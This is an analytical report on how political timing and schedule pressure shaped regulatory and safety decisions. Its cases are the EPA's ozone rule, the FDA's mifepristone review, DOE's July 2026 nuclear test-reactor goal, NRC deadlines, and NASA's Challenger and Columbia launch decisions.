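In the best-known case, President Obama openly held back a stricter limit on ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone inflames the lungs and worsens asthma. The Bush administration had set the limit at 75 parts per billion in 2008, although the EPA's scientific advisers had recommended between 60 and 70. Under Obama, the EPA reconsidered the limit and sent OIRA a final rule setting it at 70. On 2 September 2011, fourteen months before the election, Obama asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

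Obama's first stated reason was to reduce regulatory burdens and uncertainty while the economy was recovering. His second was that the EPA was already updating its review of the science and would reconsider the standard in 2013 anyway, so he did not want states to start carrying out a rule that might soon change.

The second reason has some merit, since states need years to plan for a new limit and would waste work if it changed again. But the new standard, expected in 2013, was not issued until October 2015, when the EPA faced a court deadline. The agency chose 70 parts per billion, the same level as in the withdrawn rule, so the newer science had not changed the limit and the decision came four years later. The public lost less than four years' worth of cleaner air, because states would have had years to comply with the 2011 rule and other measures were reducing smog in the meantime.

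### The FDA's review of mifepristone

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, is the most common method of abortion in the United States. The FDA approved it in 2000 and restricts its use through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a set of conditions for drugs with serious risks. One condition required patients to collect the drug in person. The agency lifted that requirement during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2021 and made the change permanent in 2023, so doctors can now prescribe the pills online and mail them, even to states that ban abortion.

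Opponents of abortion want the old condition on the abortion pill restored. Under pressure from them, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a new safety review of the pill in 2025. That December, Gorrivan, Griffin and Cohrs Zhang's Bloomberg article *FDA slow walking a long-awaited abortion pill safety study* reported that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, had told officials to delay the review until after the November 2026 midterm elections. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The health department called the allegation baseless, and Makary also denied it, according to Sadler's *Pro-Life Advocates Increase Pressure on FDA to Conduct Abortion Pill Review*.

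Louisiana had meanwhile sued the FDA to stop mail delivery. In April 2026, Judge David Joseph paused the case so that the agency could finish its review. He ordered an update within six months and, according to the anti-abortion group Live Action, warned that the pause would "not remain open-ended". The update was due on 7 October, a month before the midterms.

The FDA says in that update, *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), that it is comparing about 100,000 women who took mifepristone with about 100,000 in a comparison group, through the tenth week of pregnancy. Elsewhere it mentions surgical abortion as one comparison. Most of the data come from Sentinel, a network of databases that draws on insurer and health system records. The FDA will count a range of harmful outcomes in each group and adjust for differences between the women. It is also running TreeScan, a data-mining method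 that searches for unexpected side effects.

The study is large enough to be informative. Earlier studies put the rate of serious side effects below 0.5 percent. If the true rate were 0.5 percent in both groups, with 100,000 women in each, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.06 percentage points either side of the measured difference (1.96 × √(2 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 100,000)). With 10,000 women in each group, it would extend 0.2 points, too wide to rule out a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. But a comparison with surgical abortion can't by itself show whether mifepristone is riskier by post than in person, which is the question in dispute.

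The FDA expects results by mid-December 2026 and a report by March 2027. It has given no date for its decision on restrictions. The filing offers several reasons for the timetable:

- The agency first had to check that its databases held enough patients and enough harmful events, and that it could identify both reliably.
- It has to consider petitions that cite more than 170 publications, along with hundreds of public comments.
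- Federal courts in Hawaii and Virginia have ordered it to reconsider its 2023 decision, weighing evidence and legal factors that it had left out.

These are real tasks, and the Virginia ruling came only in July 2026. But the petitions and court orders affect the decision on restrictions more than they affect the study. The study uses existing records, so the FDA did not have to wait for new patients. The filing also omits the date staff started work on the study, which is the most important fact for assessing the charge of delay.

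Outside evidence on whether the FDA held back its review of mifepristone until after an election is patchy. Kennedy and Makary told state attorneys general in a September 2025 letter that the review was under way. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Department of Justice tells the court that FDA's review of mifepristone is* reports that the Justice Department said in a later brief that the FDA was still collecting data for a new study. The agency then estimated that the review would take less than a year. If the year began with the September letter, the report will be up to six months late. The Washington Examiner's *FDA launches mifepristone study after pressure from Trump's right flank* describes the study's launch, which came after Makary left in May 2026.

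### Accusations from both sides

Opponents of the drug say the administration put votes ahead of women's safety. Hawley, a senator from the president's own Republican Party, accused the commissioner of "playing politics with women's health" (*Hawley Letter to Makary 12.10.25*, 2025). Marjorie Dannenfelser, who leads a large anti-abortion group, called an earlier timetable an act of "political fear", according to The Washington Times (2026). After the October filing, Gavin Oxley of Americans United for Life told the Associated Press that officials were "clearly uninterested" in the drug's harms (Perrone, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*, 2026).

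Supporters of the drug suspect the same delay but fear that new restrictions will follow it. Weiss-Wolf (2026), in *Hiding Until After the Mid-Terms Won't Work*, calls the study a "grand stall tactic" and argues that new limits would be too unpopular to announce before a vote. Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Told to Wait Until After Midterms* (2026) cites a report in The Washington Sun that the administration was deliberately holding back its efforts to restrict the drug. One anti-abortion advocate predicted that "the gloves will be off" after the election.

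The agreement between the two sides is less persuasive than it looks, because both relied mostly on the same public timetable and Bloomberg report. Both also stood to gain from the accusation, since opponents of abortion could use it to press for faster action and supporters of abortion rights could use it to bring out voters.

Staff turnover, rather than politics, could also explain some of the delay. Gorrivan and colleagues note that the FDA division that would lead the review had five directors in 2025 alone, and the agency has since lost its commissioner and many reviewers. An instruction from Makary to delay is still quite plausible, since several people apparently described one and the political motive was strong. It is less certain that the instruction changed the final date, because the agency might have missed November anyway.

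If mifepristone is as safe as earlier research indicates, the delay has done patients little harm and has kept the drug easier to get. If the study finds a serious new risk, women will have faced it for months without knowing.

### The rush at the end of a presidency

When a president is about to leave office, the incentive reverses, and agencies hurry to finish rules that the next administration might abandon. These are called midnight regulations. In 2001 the economist Jay Cochran measured the rush by counting pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices. When the White House was about to change parties, the Register had about 17 percent more pages in the three months after the election than in the same months of years without an election. The Clinton administration filled more than 26,000 pages in its last three months.

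Page counts are a poor measure of quality. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist who studies regulation, found that OIRA's reviews become shorter when more major rules arrive at once, which is a reason for concern. But the Administrative Conference examined midnight rules in 2012 and concluded that most had been in preparation long before the election and that many were routine. Like the FDA's December approvals, rules signed late can follow years of work.

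A safety rule issued in a hurry can still be sound, as the EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water shows. In January 2001, days before Clinton left office, the EPA cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the rule and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The academy found that the EPA had, if anything, underestimated the cancer risk, and the administration kept the limit at 10.

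Agencies now have a reason to finish earlier. Under a 1996 law, Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority, and a new Congress can cancel rules from the last several months of the previous administration. In early 2017, Congress cancelled 14 of the Obama administration's rules. To protect a rule from this, an agency has to publish it by about the spring or early summer of the election year, when a president seeking re-election may least want a controversial rule.

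### Telling a political delay from an ordinary one

A long wait is, by itself, weak evidence that officials held a decision back for political reasons. OIRA's formal review accounted for an average of only 5.8 percent of the time needed to make an economically significant rule, according to Legal Planet's *The slow pace of rulemaking* (2016), so most rules are slow for reasons unrelated to the White House. Comparing contentious decisions with routine ones is more useful, because a staff shortage should delay both, whereas a political hold should mainly delay the contentious ones.

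Suppose contentious rules normally take 60 days and routine ones 45, but in an election year they take 130 and 55. The extra 10 days for routine rules are a rough measure of the general slowdown. Contentious rules take an extra 70 days, and the 60 days that the general slowdown doesn't explain may be due to politics. They may also reflect extra lobbying or harder analysis, so it helps to check whether the gap closes soon after the vote. Copeland's interviews suggest this kind of selective delay in 2012, but his averages don't separate contentious rules from routine ones. Averages can't be used for a single decision such as the mifepristone review, where the best evidence would be a dated work plan from before anyone raised the election, along with a record of who changed it and why.

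Such records are rare because an official can delay a decision without writing anything down. In 2012 the EPA's deputy administrator and Sunstein talked at least once a week about rules that affected the economy, according to the Post report that Common Dreams quotes. Such a conversation can stop a rule before the agency submits it. If OIRA sends a rule back, it has to publish a letter with its reasons, but if the agency withdraws the rule, nobody has to give the public an explanation, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. People who know of an instruction to delay usually have careers to protect. All seven officials who told the Post about the 2012 delays stayed anonymous, according to ISHN's *Washington Post accuses Obama administration of deliberately delaying rulemaking*.

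An official who wants to delay a decision can nearly always give a true reason, because some useful work remains, such as another analysis or round of comments. Even complete records may not show the motive. OIRA published a letter about the ozone rule, and Obama gave his reasons the same day. He may have been worried about the economy, the election or both, and any of these would have led him to the same decision.

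## The US goal of starting new nuclear reactors by 4 July 2026

In a written order on 23 May 2025, President Trump directed the Department of Energy to run a pilot programme for new reactor designs. The goal was for at least three test reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, with each splitting atom causing on average one more to split. Reaching criticality counts as starting the reactor, even if it produces almost no heat.

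The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), sets criticality by July only as a "goal", with no penalty for missing it, but requires that the energy secretary "shall approve at least three reactors". The president set this minimum number of safety approvals before the programme had received any designs. If reviewers had found only two designs acceptable, the secretary could have refused the rest on legal grounds, but would have fallen short of the order's minimum.

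Trump's order also changed who approves privately built test reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, has licensed commercial reactors since 1975. The Energy Department regulates its own reactors, which are mostly for research and weapons work. The order puts privately built test reactors under the department by treating them as research, provided they produce no commercial electricity.

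The order gives test reactors at the department's own sites two years to go from a complete application to safe operation. The pilot had a little over 13 months from the day Trump signed the order, including the time to choose the companies. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, said in NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) that research reactors typically take at least two years just to build.

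### Four reactors in a month

In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for the pilot. Ten companies were behind them, including Oklo, Valar Atomics, Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Antares Nuclear. The companies had to fund the projects themselves, but the programme offered faster approval. By mid-November only Aalo, Valar and Oklo had broken ground, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The progress so far* (2025).

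In March 2026 the department expanded the pilot into a lasting programme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear EOs*, 2026). An eleventh company, Deployable Energy, reached criticality through the Launch Pad.

| Reactor | First critical in 2026 | Place | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | Pilot |
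| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Launch Pad |
| Aalo critical test reactor | 4 July, 12:20 a.m. | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Oklo Groves | August | Near Lockhart, Texas | Pilot |

The Department of Energy (2026) declared the goal met on 1 July, after Unity started. This count was generous, because the order called for a pilot outside the national laboratories, and Unity was neither part of the pilot nor outside a laboratory. Of the four reactors that started by the deadline, only Valar's was outside a national laboratory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline*. The looser reading of the order was probably better for safety, since the Idaho laboratory is a remote government site whose staff have decades of experience with reactors.

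The other companies seem to have lost little besides publicity by missing the date. Oklo's Groves reactor was about a month late. The department then cleared its last "hold point", a stage at which an operator must stop until it has permission to continue, and the reactor could begin unrestricted operations in November (World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026)). Deep Fission, which is building underground, had only reached approval of its safety design in early August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

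### Reactors that make almost no heat

All four reactors that met the date did so in zero-power tests. Five months earlier, Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat (2026), wrote in *Aalo's 2026 Plan* that a company can build and license a reactor running at only watts or kilowatts "extremely fast", because it needs no elaborate cooling and has no realistic chance of overheating. Aalo's planned power plant, Aalo-X, is designed to produce 30 megawatts of heat, and Arafat expected it to reach criticality in early 2027. To meet the July date, the company built a separate test reactor with a full-scale core, but the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Aalo-X itself had gone critical.

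A test reactor running at one kilowatt is far less hazardous than a 30-megawatt reactor. Just after shutdown, a reactor that has run for a long time still gives off 6 or 7 percent of its operating heat because its fission products keep decaying. For the 30-megawatt reactor, that is about 2 megawatts, and the fuel can melt if nothing carries the heat away. For the test reactor, it is about 65 watts, roughly what an old light bulb gives off. The test reactor also builds up very little radioactive material that could escape in an accident. People working beside it still face some danger from a sudden surge in the chain reaction. An operator at a zero-power reactor in Buenos Aires died after such a surge in 1983.

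The date therefore influenced what the companies asked the department to approve, as well as when they asked. This is a fairly benign way to meet a deadline, and the tests were useful in themselves. Engineers have built zero-power reactors since the first one in Chicago in 1942, and Aalo planned to use its own to measure how strongly each control rod affects the reaction before running the same core at power. But the tests left out the cooling systems, and loss of cooling caused the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

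The zero-power tests also partly explain how the companies reached criticality sooner than sceptics expected. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to criticality, but its building did not have to hold a working power plant. Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, told KSL that the company next aimed to make power in the same reactor before 4 July (*Valar Atomics' nuclear reactor reaches criticality in Utah*). The department's announcement on 6 July lists only criticality for Valar.

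### Rewritten rules

The Energy Department governs its reactors through federal regulations and internal directives called orders. It must give public notice and take comments before changing a regulation, but it can change an order on its own. It used to publish these orders in a database. Over the autumn and winter of 2025, its staff rewrote more than a dozen of them for the new reactors and shared the new versions with the companies but not the public.

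NPR obtained copies and counted more than 750 pages of cuts, leaving about a third of the original length. Seven security directives totalling over 500 pages became one 23-page order. The new versions dropped the rule that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. They no longer required a named engineer for each critical safety system, and they raised the worker dose at which an official accident investigation is required. The department had prohibited discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, with a few exceptions, but the new wording is only that they "should be avoided".

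The department said it had removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardising safety. That can't be judged from page counts, because a long manual may contain a lot of repetition. Huff agreed that the exposure rule was worth reconsidering, since some operators apply it far more strictly than is reasonable. But she said the environmental changes clearly loosened the rules, and she would have wanted the public to discuss them. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, doubted that the cuts would even save time, because companies can see from detailed rules how to comply.

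According to NPR (2026), the department exempted new reactors from environmental review in early February and published the new orders about a month after NPR's report.

The anniversary probably explains the haste of the cuts and some of the secrecy around them better than it explains their content. The administration wanted to abandon the exposure rule everywhere, including at the NRC, which had no July deadline. With a later deadline, the department might have made much the same cuts after public comment.

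### Who reviewed the designs

About 30 Energy Department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the 11 projects, which is fewer than four people per design. In November 2025 the department's nuclear office emailed universities to ask for volunteers, citing "anticipated resource constraints", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025).

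The president's order also gave each applicant a team of officials to help it through the process, which the department called a "Concierge Team". Every member reports directly to the energy secretary, who is responsible for the July goal. The department said that being on the team gave nobody authority over the safety reviewers. But the order says the team should include offices with the power to "oppose, or approve" an application, so officials with a say in the approval could also have the job of helping the applicant get it.

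Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told company heads in June 2025 that officials would do "whatever we need" to ensure the government didn't stop them from reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety until the 1970s, when Congress split it up over this kind of conflict and the NRC took over the safety work. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said of the pilot, "This is how to have an accident."

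Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for its Aurora reactor because the application had significant gaps in its description of possible accidents. The department later chose a test version of that design for the pilot. Oklo says it won its places in open competition and has continued its safety analyses throughout. There is no evidence that Wright's connection to Oklo influenced a review, and none of the four reactors that met the deadline was Oklo's.

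The length of each department review does not seem to be public. By December 2025, four projects had presented preliminary designs, and the department expected its first approvals early in 2026. Antares started its reactor in June, so selection, review and construction took ten months from August 2025. The NRC took ten months on the construction permit alone for Hermes 2, a test reactor nearly identical to one its staff had just reviewed, and 22 months to review NuScale's small power reactor (NRC). Both are much more hazardous than a zero-power test reactor, so the difference in time does not show how much checking the department left out.

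### Reasons to hurry

Supporters of the date point out that the American industry has built few reactors in recent decades. Only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation, compared with 133 of those authorized in the previous 24 years. High building costs and cheap gas contributed to that, but licensing delays were expensive too, because a company earns nothing from a plant until it runs. Data centres are also increasing the demand for electricity.

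Taylor argues that "you actually have to turn reactors on" to learn how they behave, and that data from real machines will make later ones safer. Nick Touran, an independent nuclear consultant, notes that the worst possible accident is less severe in a smaller reactor. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that even a small reactor can leak, and that the danger grows if companies build near towns without emergency plans.

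Arafat calls the deadline a "forcing function", and it does seem to have concentrated effort. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the advocacy group ClearPath, say the goal "turned out to be conservative". Their argument supports a tight schedule, but not the choice of 4 July over, say, October. Aalo planned to start its power plant in 2027 in any case, so if a reviewer had needed three more months, the delay would mainly have meant missing the 4 July celebration.

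### The 18-month limit on NRC decisions

On the same day in May 2025, Trump signed a separate order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), that set deadlines for the NRC's reviews. The NRC must decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, and on an application to keep an existing reactor running within a year. A 2024 law had allowed 25 months for certain new reactors, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

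NRC reviewers have less flexibility under this clock than FDA reviewers have under theirs. It can stop only if the applicant is at fault, so reviewers get no extra time when they raise a difficult question themselves. Both agencies can meet a deadline by refusing an application, but Trump's order also requires that a "reasonably diligent applicant" be able to succeed in the time allowed.

Drug companies' fees paid for extra reviewers, whereas the NRC bills applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadline by capping the fees it can recover. The cap removes any temptation to prolong a review for the fees, which the order accuses the agency of doing, but it also makes questions raised late in a review the most expensive for the NRC to pursue. Suppose the cap covers 20,000 hours at $300 each, and a late safety question brings the total to 22,000. The NRC then has to find $600,000 elsewhere.

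So far the NRC has applied a softer version of the order's 18-month deadline. According to the NRC, the fee caps are in force, but the 18 months run from the day it accepts an application to the day its staff finish their safety evaluation. Under the order, they run from the first required step, which comes earlier, to the final decision. For example, TerraPower applied for a permit for its Wyoming plant in March 2024. The NRC accepted the application that May and issued the permit in March 2026, 24 months after filing, but it could say that its technical review took less than 18 months.

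TerraPower applied for its construction permit before the order. Two months after the order, the NRC moved its target for a decision from August 2026 to the end of 2025, then missed the new date by three months (American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*). The delay suggests that reviewers could still take more time when they needed it, as do the FDA's late decisions on some voucher drugs. For a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, NRC staff recommended a permit in June 2026, about six months earlier than the NRC had first expected to finish.

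Trump also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations. The NRC had 33 rules in progress in May, compared with its usual three to six a year, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said "We are not rushing our work" but acknowledged that some rules would be late. One of them is the rule that would make the 18-month licensing limit binding, which the NRC was still leaving to "a future rulemaking" on 1 December.

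### Whether safety suffered

Nobody outside the department can tell whether the July date made the test reactors less safe. No accident at any of the four is publicly known, but that is weak evidence of safety. Even if each start had carried a 50 percent chance of an accident, the chance of all four going well would have been about 6 percent. The true risk was surely far lower, for the physical reasons Arafat gives, but the safe starts add little evidence beyond those reasons.

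The department's review records would be better evidence. They could show when it approved each design, which analyses its experts requested but did not receive, and whether anyone senior overruled them. The NRC routinely publishes much of this kind of material. Without the department's records, the new rules and the Concierge Teams show that reviewers worked under pressure. They don't establish whether any reviewer approved something they would otherwise have refused.

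The quality of these reviews will matter more once companies apply for commercial licences. A rule the NRC finalized in October 2026 lets an applicant cite an earlier Energy Department authorization as evidence that its design works safely. Macfarlane had warned that the real risk was relying on a hasty review for dozens or hundreds of later reactors. The rule does require applicants to address any change in the design, its hazards or its site. If the NRC enforces this requirement strictly, approval of a zero-power test should count for very little when a company wants to run the same core at 30 megawatts.

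## Launch schedules and safety decisions in the Space Shuttle programme

More is known about how officials decided to fly the Space Shuttle than about how the Energy Department's reviewers reached their decisions on the test reactors, which outsiders can't see. After Challenger's crew died in January 1986 and Columbia's in February 2003, official inquiries published charts, emails and sworn testimony about the decisions to fly. NASA, the US space agency, both gave the safety approvals and set the launch dates.

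### The flight rate before Challenger

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which was only possible if it flew often. An early plan was to launch every week. In 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, even nine flights strained the system. To prepare Challenger, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles because spares were so short. Many contract employees at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off.

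Frequent flights also left less time to learn from each one. NASA held Challenger's flight readiness review, the formal meeting to certify a shuttle as fit to launch, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, an inspection of that mission's boosters found erosion in an O-ring, one of the rubber rings that seal the joints between booster segments.

The commission's best example of a date affecting safety is Centaur, a rocket stage that never flew on the shuttle. Two shuttles were to carry Centaurs, full of volatile propellant, in May 1986. Missing the launch period meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. NASA had granted several safety waivers and left out improvements that it planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million for safety and operational improvements to the same two Centaurs.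 The accident had made everyone more cautious, but the improvements had been available before, and NASA had left them out because it was rushing to launch.

### The night before the launch

NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times from 22 January when crosswinds stopped an attempt on the 27th. It rescheduled the launch for 9:38 the next morning, with a forecast temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). In Utah, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them slower to seal the joints.

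The Thiokol engineers' main evidence that cold was dangerous came from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. But a flight at 75°F had also left some soot, and when NASA staff asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't. In a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

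Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, were on the other end of the call. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, reportedly asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He later explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without one. This was a fair objection to a permanent rule, but earlier that evening Thiokol had discussed waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

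Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, reasoning that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the second would seal if the first failed. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of the launch.

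The Marshall managers considered the issue closed and did not pass it on to Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the senior officials responsible for the launch decision. Hot gas escaped through a booster joint, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody had announced the change, and Lund noticed it only several days later.

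The same engineering estimate can delay a launch or allow it, depending on the decision rule. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 percent chance that a cold seal will fail. A rule to fly only when the risk is clearly below 1 percent would delay the launch, while a rule to fly unless failure is more likely than not would allow it. The estimate is too vague to change the mind of someone who starts from either rule.

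The launch time made this reversal of the burden of proof more dangerous. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. With a few more weeks they might have had an answer, but 13 hours before launch, whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

By that night, NASA had inspected the recovered boosters from 23 flights and found O-ring damage or soot in this type of joint on seven. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damage or soot, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This figure overstates the case a little because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the results. Even so, the pattern across all the flights was much stronger evidence than the two-flight comparison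 on which the argument had centred, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had put all the flights together.

### The State of the Union rumour

President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of 28 January, and the flight had attracted enormous publicity because one of the crew, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher. After the accident, the press reported rumours that someone had pushed NASA to launch in time for a live link with the crew during the speech.

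Everyone with a key role in the launch decision testified under oath to the Rogers Commission that there had been no outside pressure, and many people with smaller roles gave sworn statements. Investigators interviewed everyone who would have had to arrange a link, and all said that no one had planned one. The crew's schedule included three live broadcasts, none connected with the speech. NASA did not schedule such broadcasts in the first 48 hours after a launch, to give the crew time to adjust.

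The 48-hour practice is the most persuasive point because it does not depend on anyone's honesty about that night. By 27 January it was too late to arrange a link during the speech, so launching the next morning would not have made one possible. This timing does not rule out a simpler motive, such as giving the president a successful launch to mention, but the sworn denials count against that. Moore and Aldrich, who were better placed than Thiokol's managers to hear from Washington, also did not know about the O-ring objection, so they could not have overruled it to please the White House.

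The commission found that Thiokol changed its mind to accommodate a major customer. The commission also criticised the flight rate, but did not claim that anyone cited it during the call.

### A fixed date for the space station

By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. Its new plan scheduled a shuttle launch for 19 February 2004 to carry Node 2, the module that would complete the station's American core. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) accepts that this date was realistic when NASA chose it. Technical problems in the shuttle fleet then delayed flights, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, it needed ten launches in less than 16 months to meet it.

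Managers tracked the days of margin, meaning how much time they could still lose without missing the 19 February target for launching Node 2. This margin usually took up more than half the slides in monthly briefings for NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target date. To win back days, the programmes planned holiday work and a third shift, shortened some tests and reduced the requirements for structural inspections. In December 2002 the managers estimated that Node 2 would probably launch between 19 March and 19 April, but their slide still gave the target as 19 February.

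### How foam strikes became acceptable

The shuttle's external tank was covered in insulating foam, and its original specifications did not allow debris that could endanger the crew, but foam came off from the first flight in 1981 onwards. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front attachment between tank and shuttle. NASA had noticed three losses from this ramp by 1992 and classed each as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to resolve the problem, or show that it was not dangerous, before the next launch. In October 2002 another piece came off and dented a ring on one of the boosters. Managers assigned only an "action", a task to find the cause and propose a fix. The report was due on 5 December, after the next launch, which was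 planned for 10 November. The due date then slipped until after Columbia's flight.

A slide at the readiness review for the November launch included the words "safe to fly with no new concerns" about the tank and a false statement that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of the ramp keeping its foam at 99 percent. But NASA then knew of four foam losses in 111 flights, a loss rate of 3.6 percent even if the ramp kept its foam on every flight without usable pictures. The accident board had the old pictures checked and found two more losses. Including Columbia's last flight, that made seven losses in 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent.

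Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the bipod ramp hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked about the reasoning that had cleared the previous flight, in November 2002. On 21 January she emailed the shuttle programme manager: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". According to the accident investigation board, most of her questions were about whether the strike would delay the next launch. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

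### How much the schedule mattered

Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that every manager denied schedule pressure while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board sided with the workers, but concluded only that the Node 2 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes in October and January.

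The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave at least as much weight to other causes as to schedule pressure. The shuttle programme had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. The board thought NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

Managers had grown used to foam damage years before anyone chose the 2004 date, so the date can't explain their general attitude. The change in October 2002 is harder to explain without the date. The fourth known loss of foam from the ramp was no less serious than the first three, but by then the schedule had no slack. Delaying the November flight past early December would also have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit.

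### Is this just hindsight?

Every launch has a scheduled date, so accident investigators can always find a deadline close to the accident. The 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident also had schedules, but nobody examined their readiness meetings for signs of pressure. Witnesses who know the outcome may also remember their doubts as stronger than they were. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, observes that the Rogers Commission's interpretation "has dominated discourse about Challenger".

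The effect of schedule pressure can be tested fairly using only what people wrote before each accident. In its charts of 27 January, Thiokol advised against launching Challenger below 53°F, so the warning predates the accident. But those charts do not show that the flight rate changed anyone's mind. The April remark is the closest thing to a complaint about the schedule, and it comes from later testimony. The argument that the schedule caused the Challenger decision is therefore weaker than its fame suggests, and there is much better evidence that managers demanded the wrong kind of proof.

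The written evidence is stronger for Columbia. The margin charts, the screensaver, the action with the late due date and Ham's email all predate the break-up. They show that managers were cutting requirements to protect a date they did not expect to meet.

A looser schedule might not have saved Columbia's crew. NASA spent two and a half years working on the foam after the accident, yet a large piece still came off the tank on the next shuttle flight, in July 2005. A delay of a few weeks in 2002 is therefore unlikely to have solved the problem. Classifying the 2002 foam loss as an anomaly might still have helped, by making managers take the strike on Columbia's wing seriously while the crew was in orbit.

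### An authority outside the programme

The shuttle's managers were responsible for cost and schedule, and could also waive technical requirements. To separate these jobs, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would own the shuttle's technical standards and alone could grant waivers. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the managers who needed the November launch could not have downgraded the October foam loss by themselves.

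NASA first set up the authority as a network of specialists across its centres. After the 2005 flight, new administrator Michael Griffin and the chief engineer moved it into the centres' existing engineering departments. This put the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but also to the organisations doing the work.

Even before that flight, some members of the panel overseeing NASA's recovery complained, in observations published by SpaceRef, that the agency's leaders had concentrated on the board's required fixes and neglected the deeper organisational problems. According to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, the *Florida Today* newspaper's review of NASA documents found that managers had bowed to schedule pressure again while preparing the shuttle's return.

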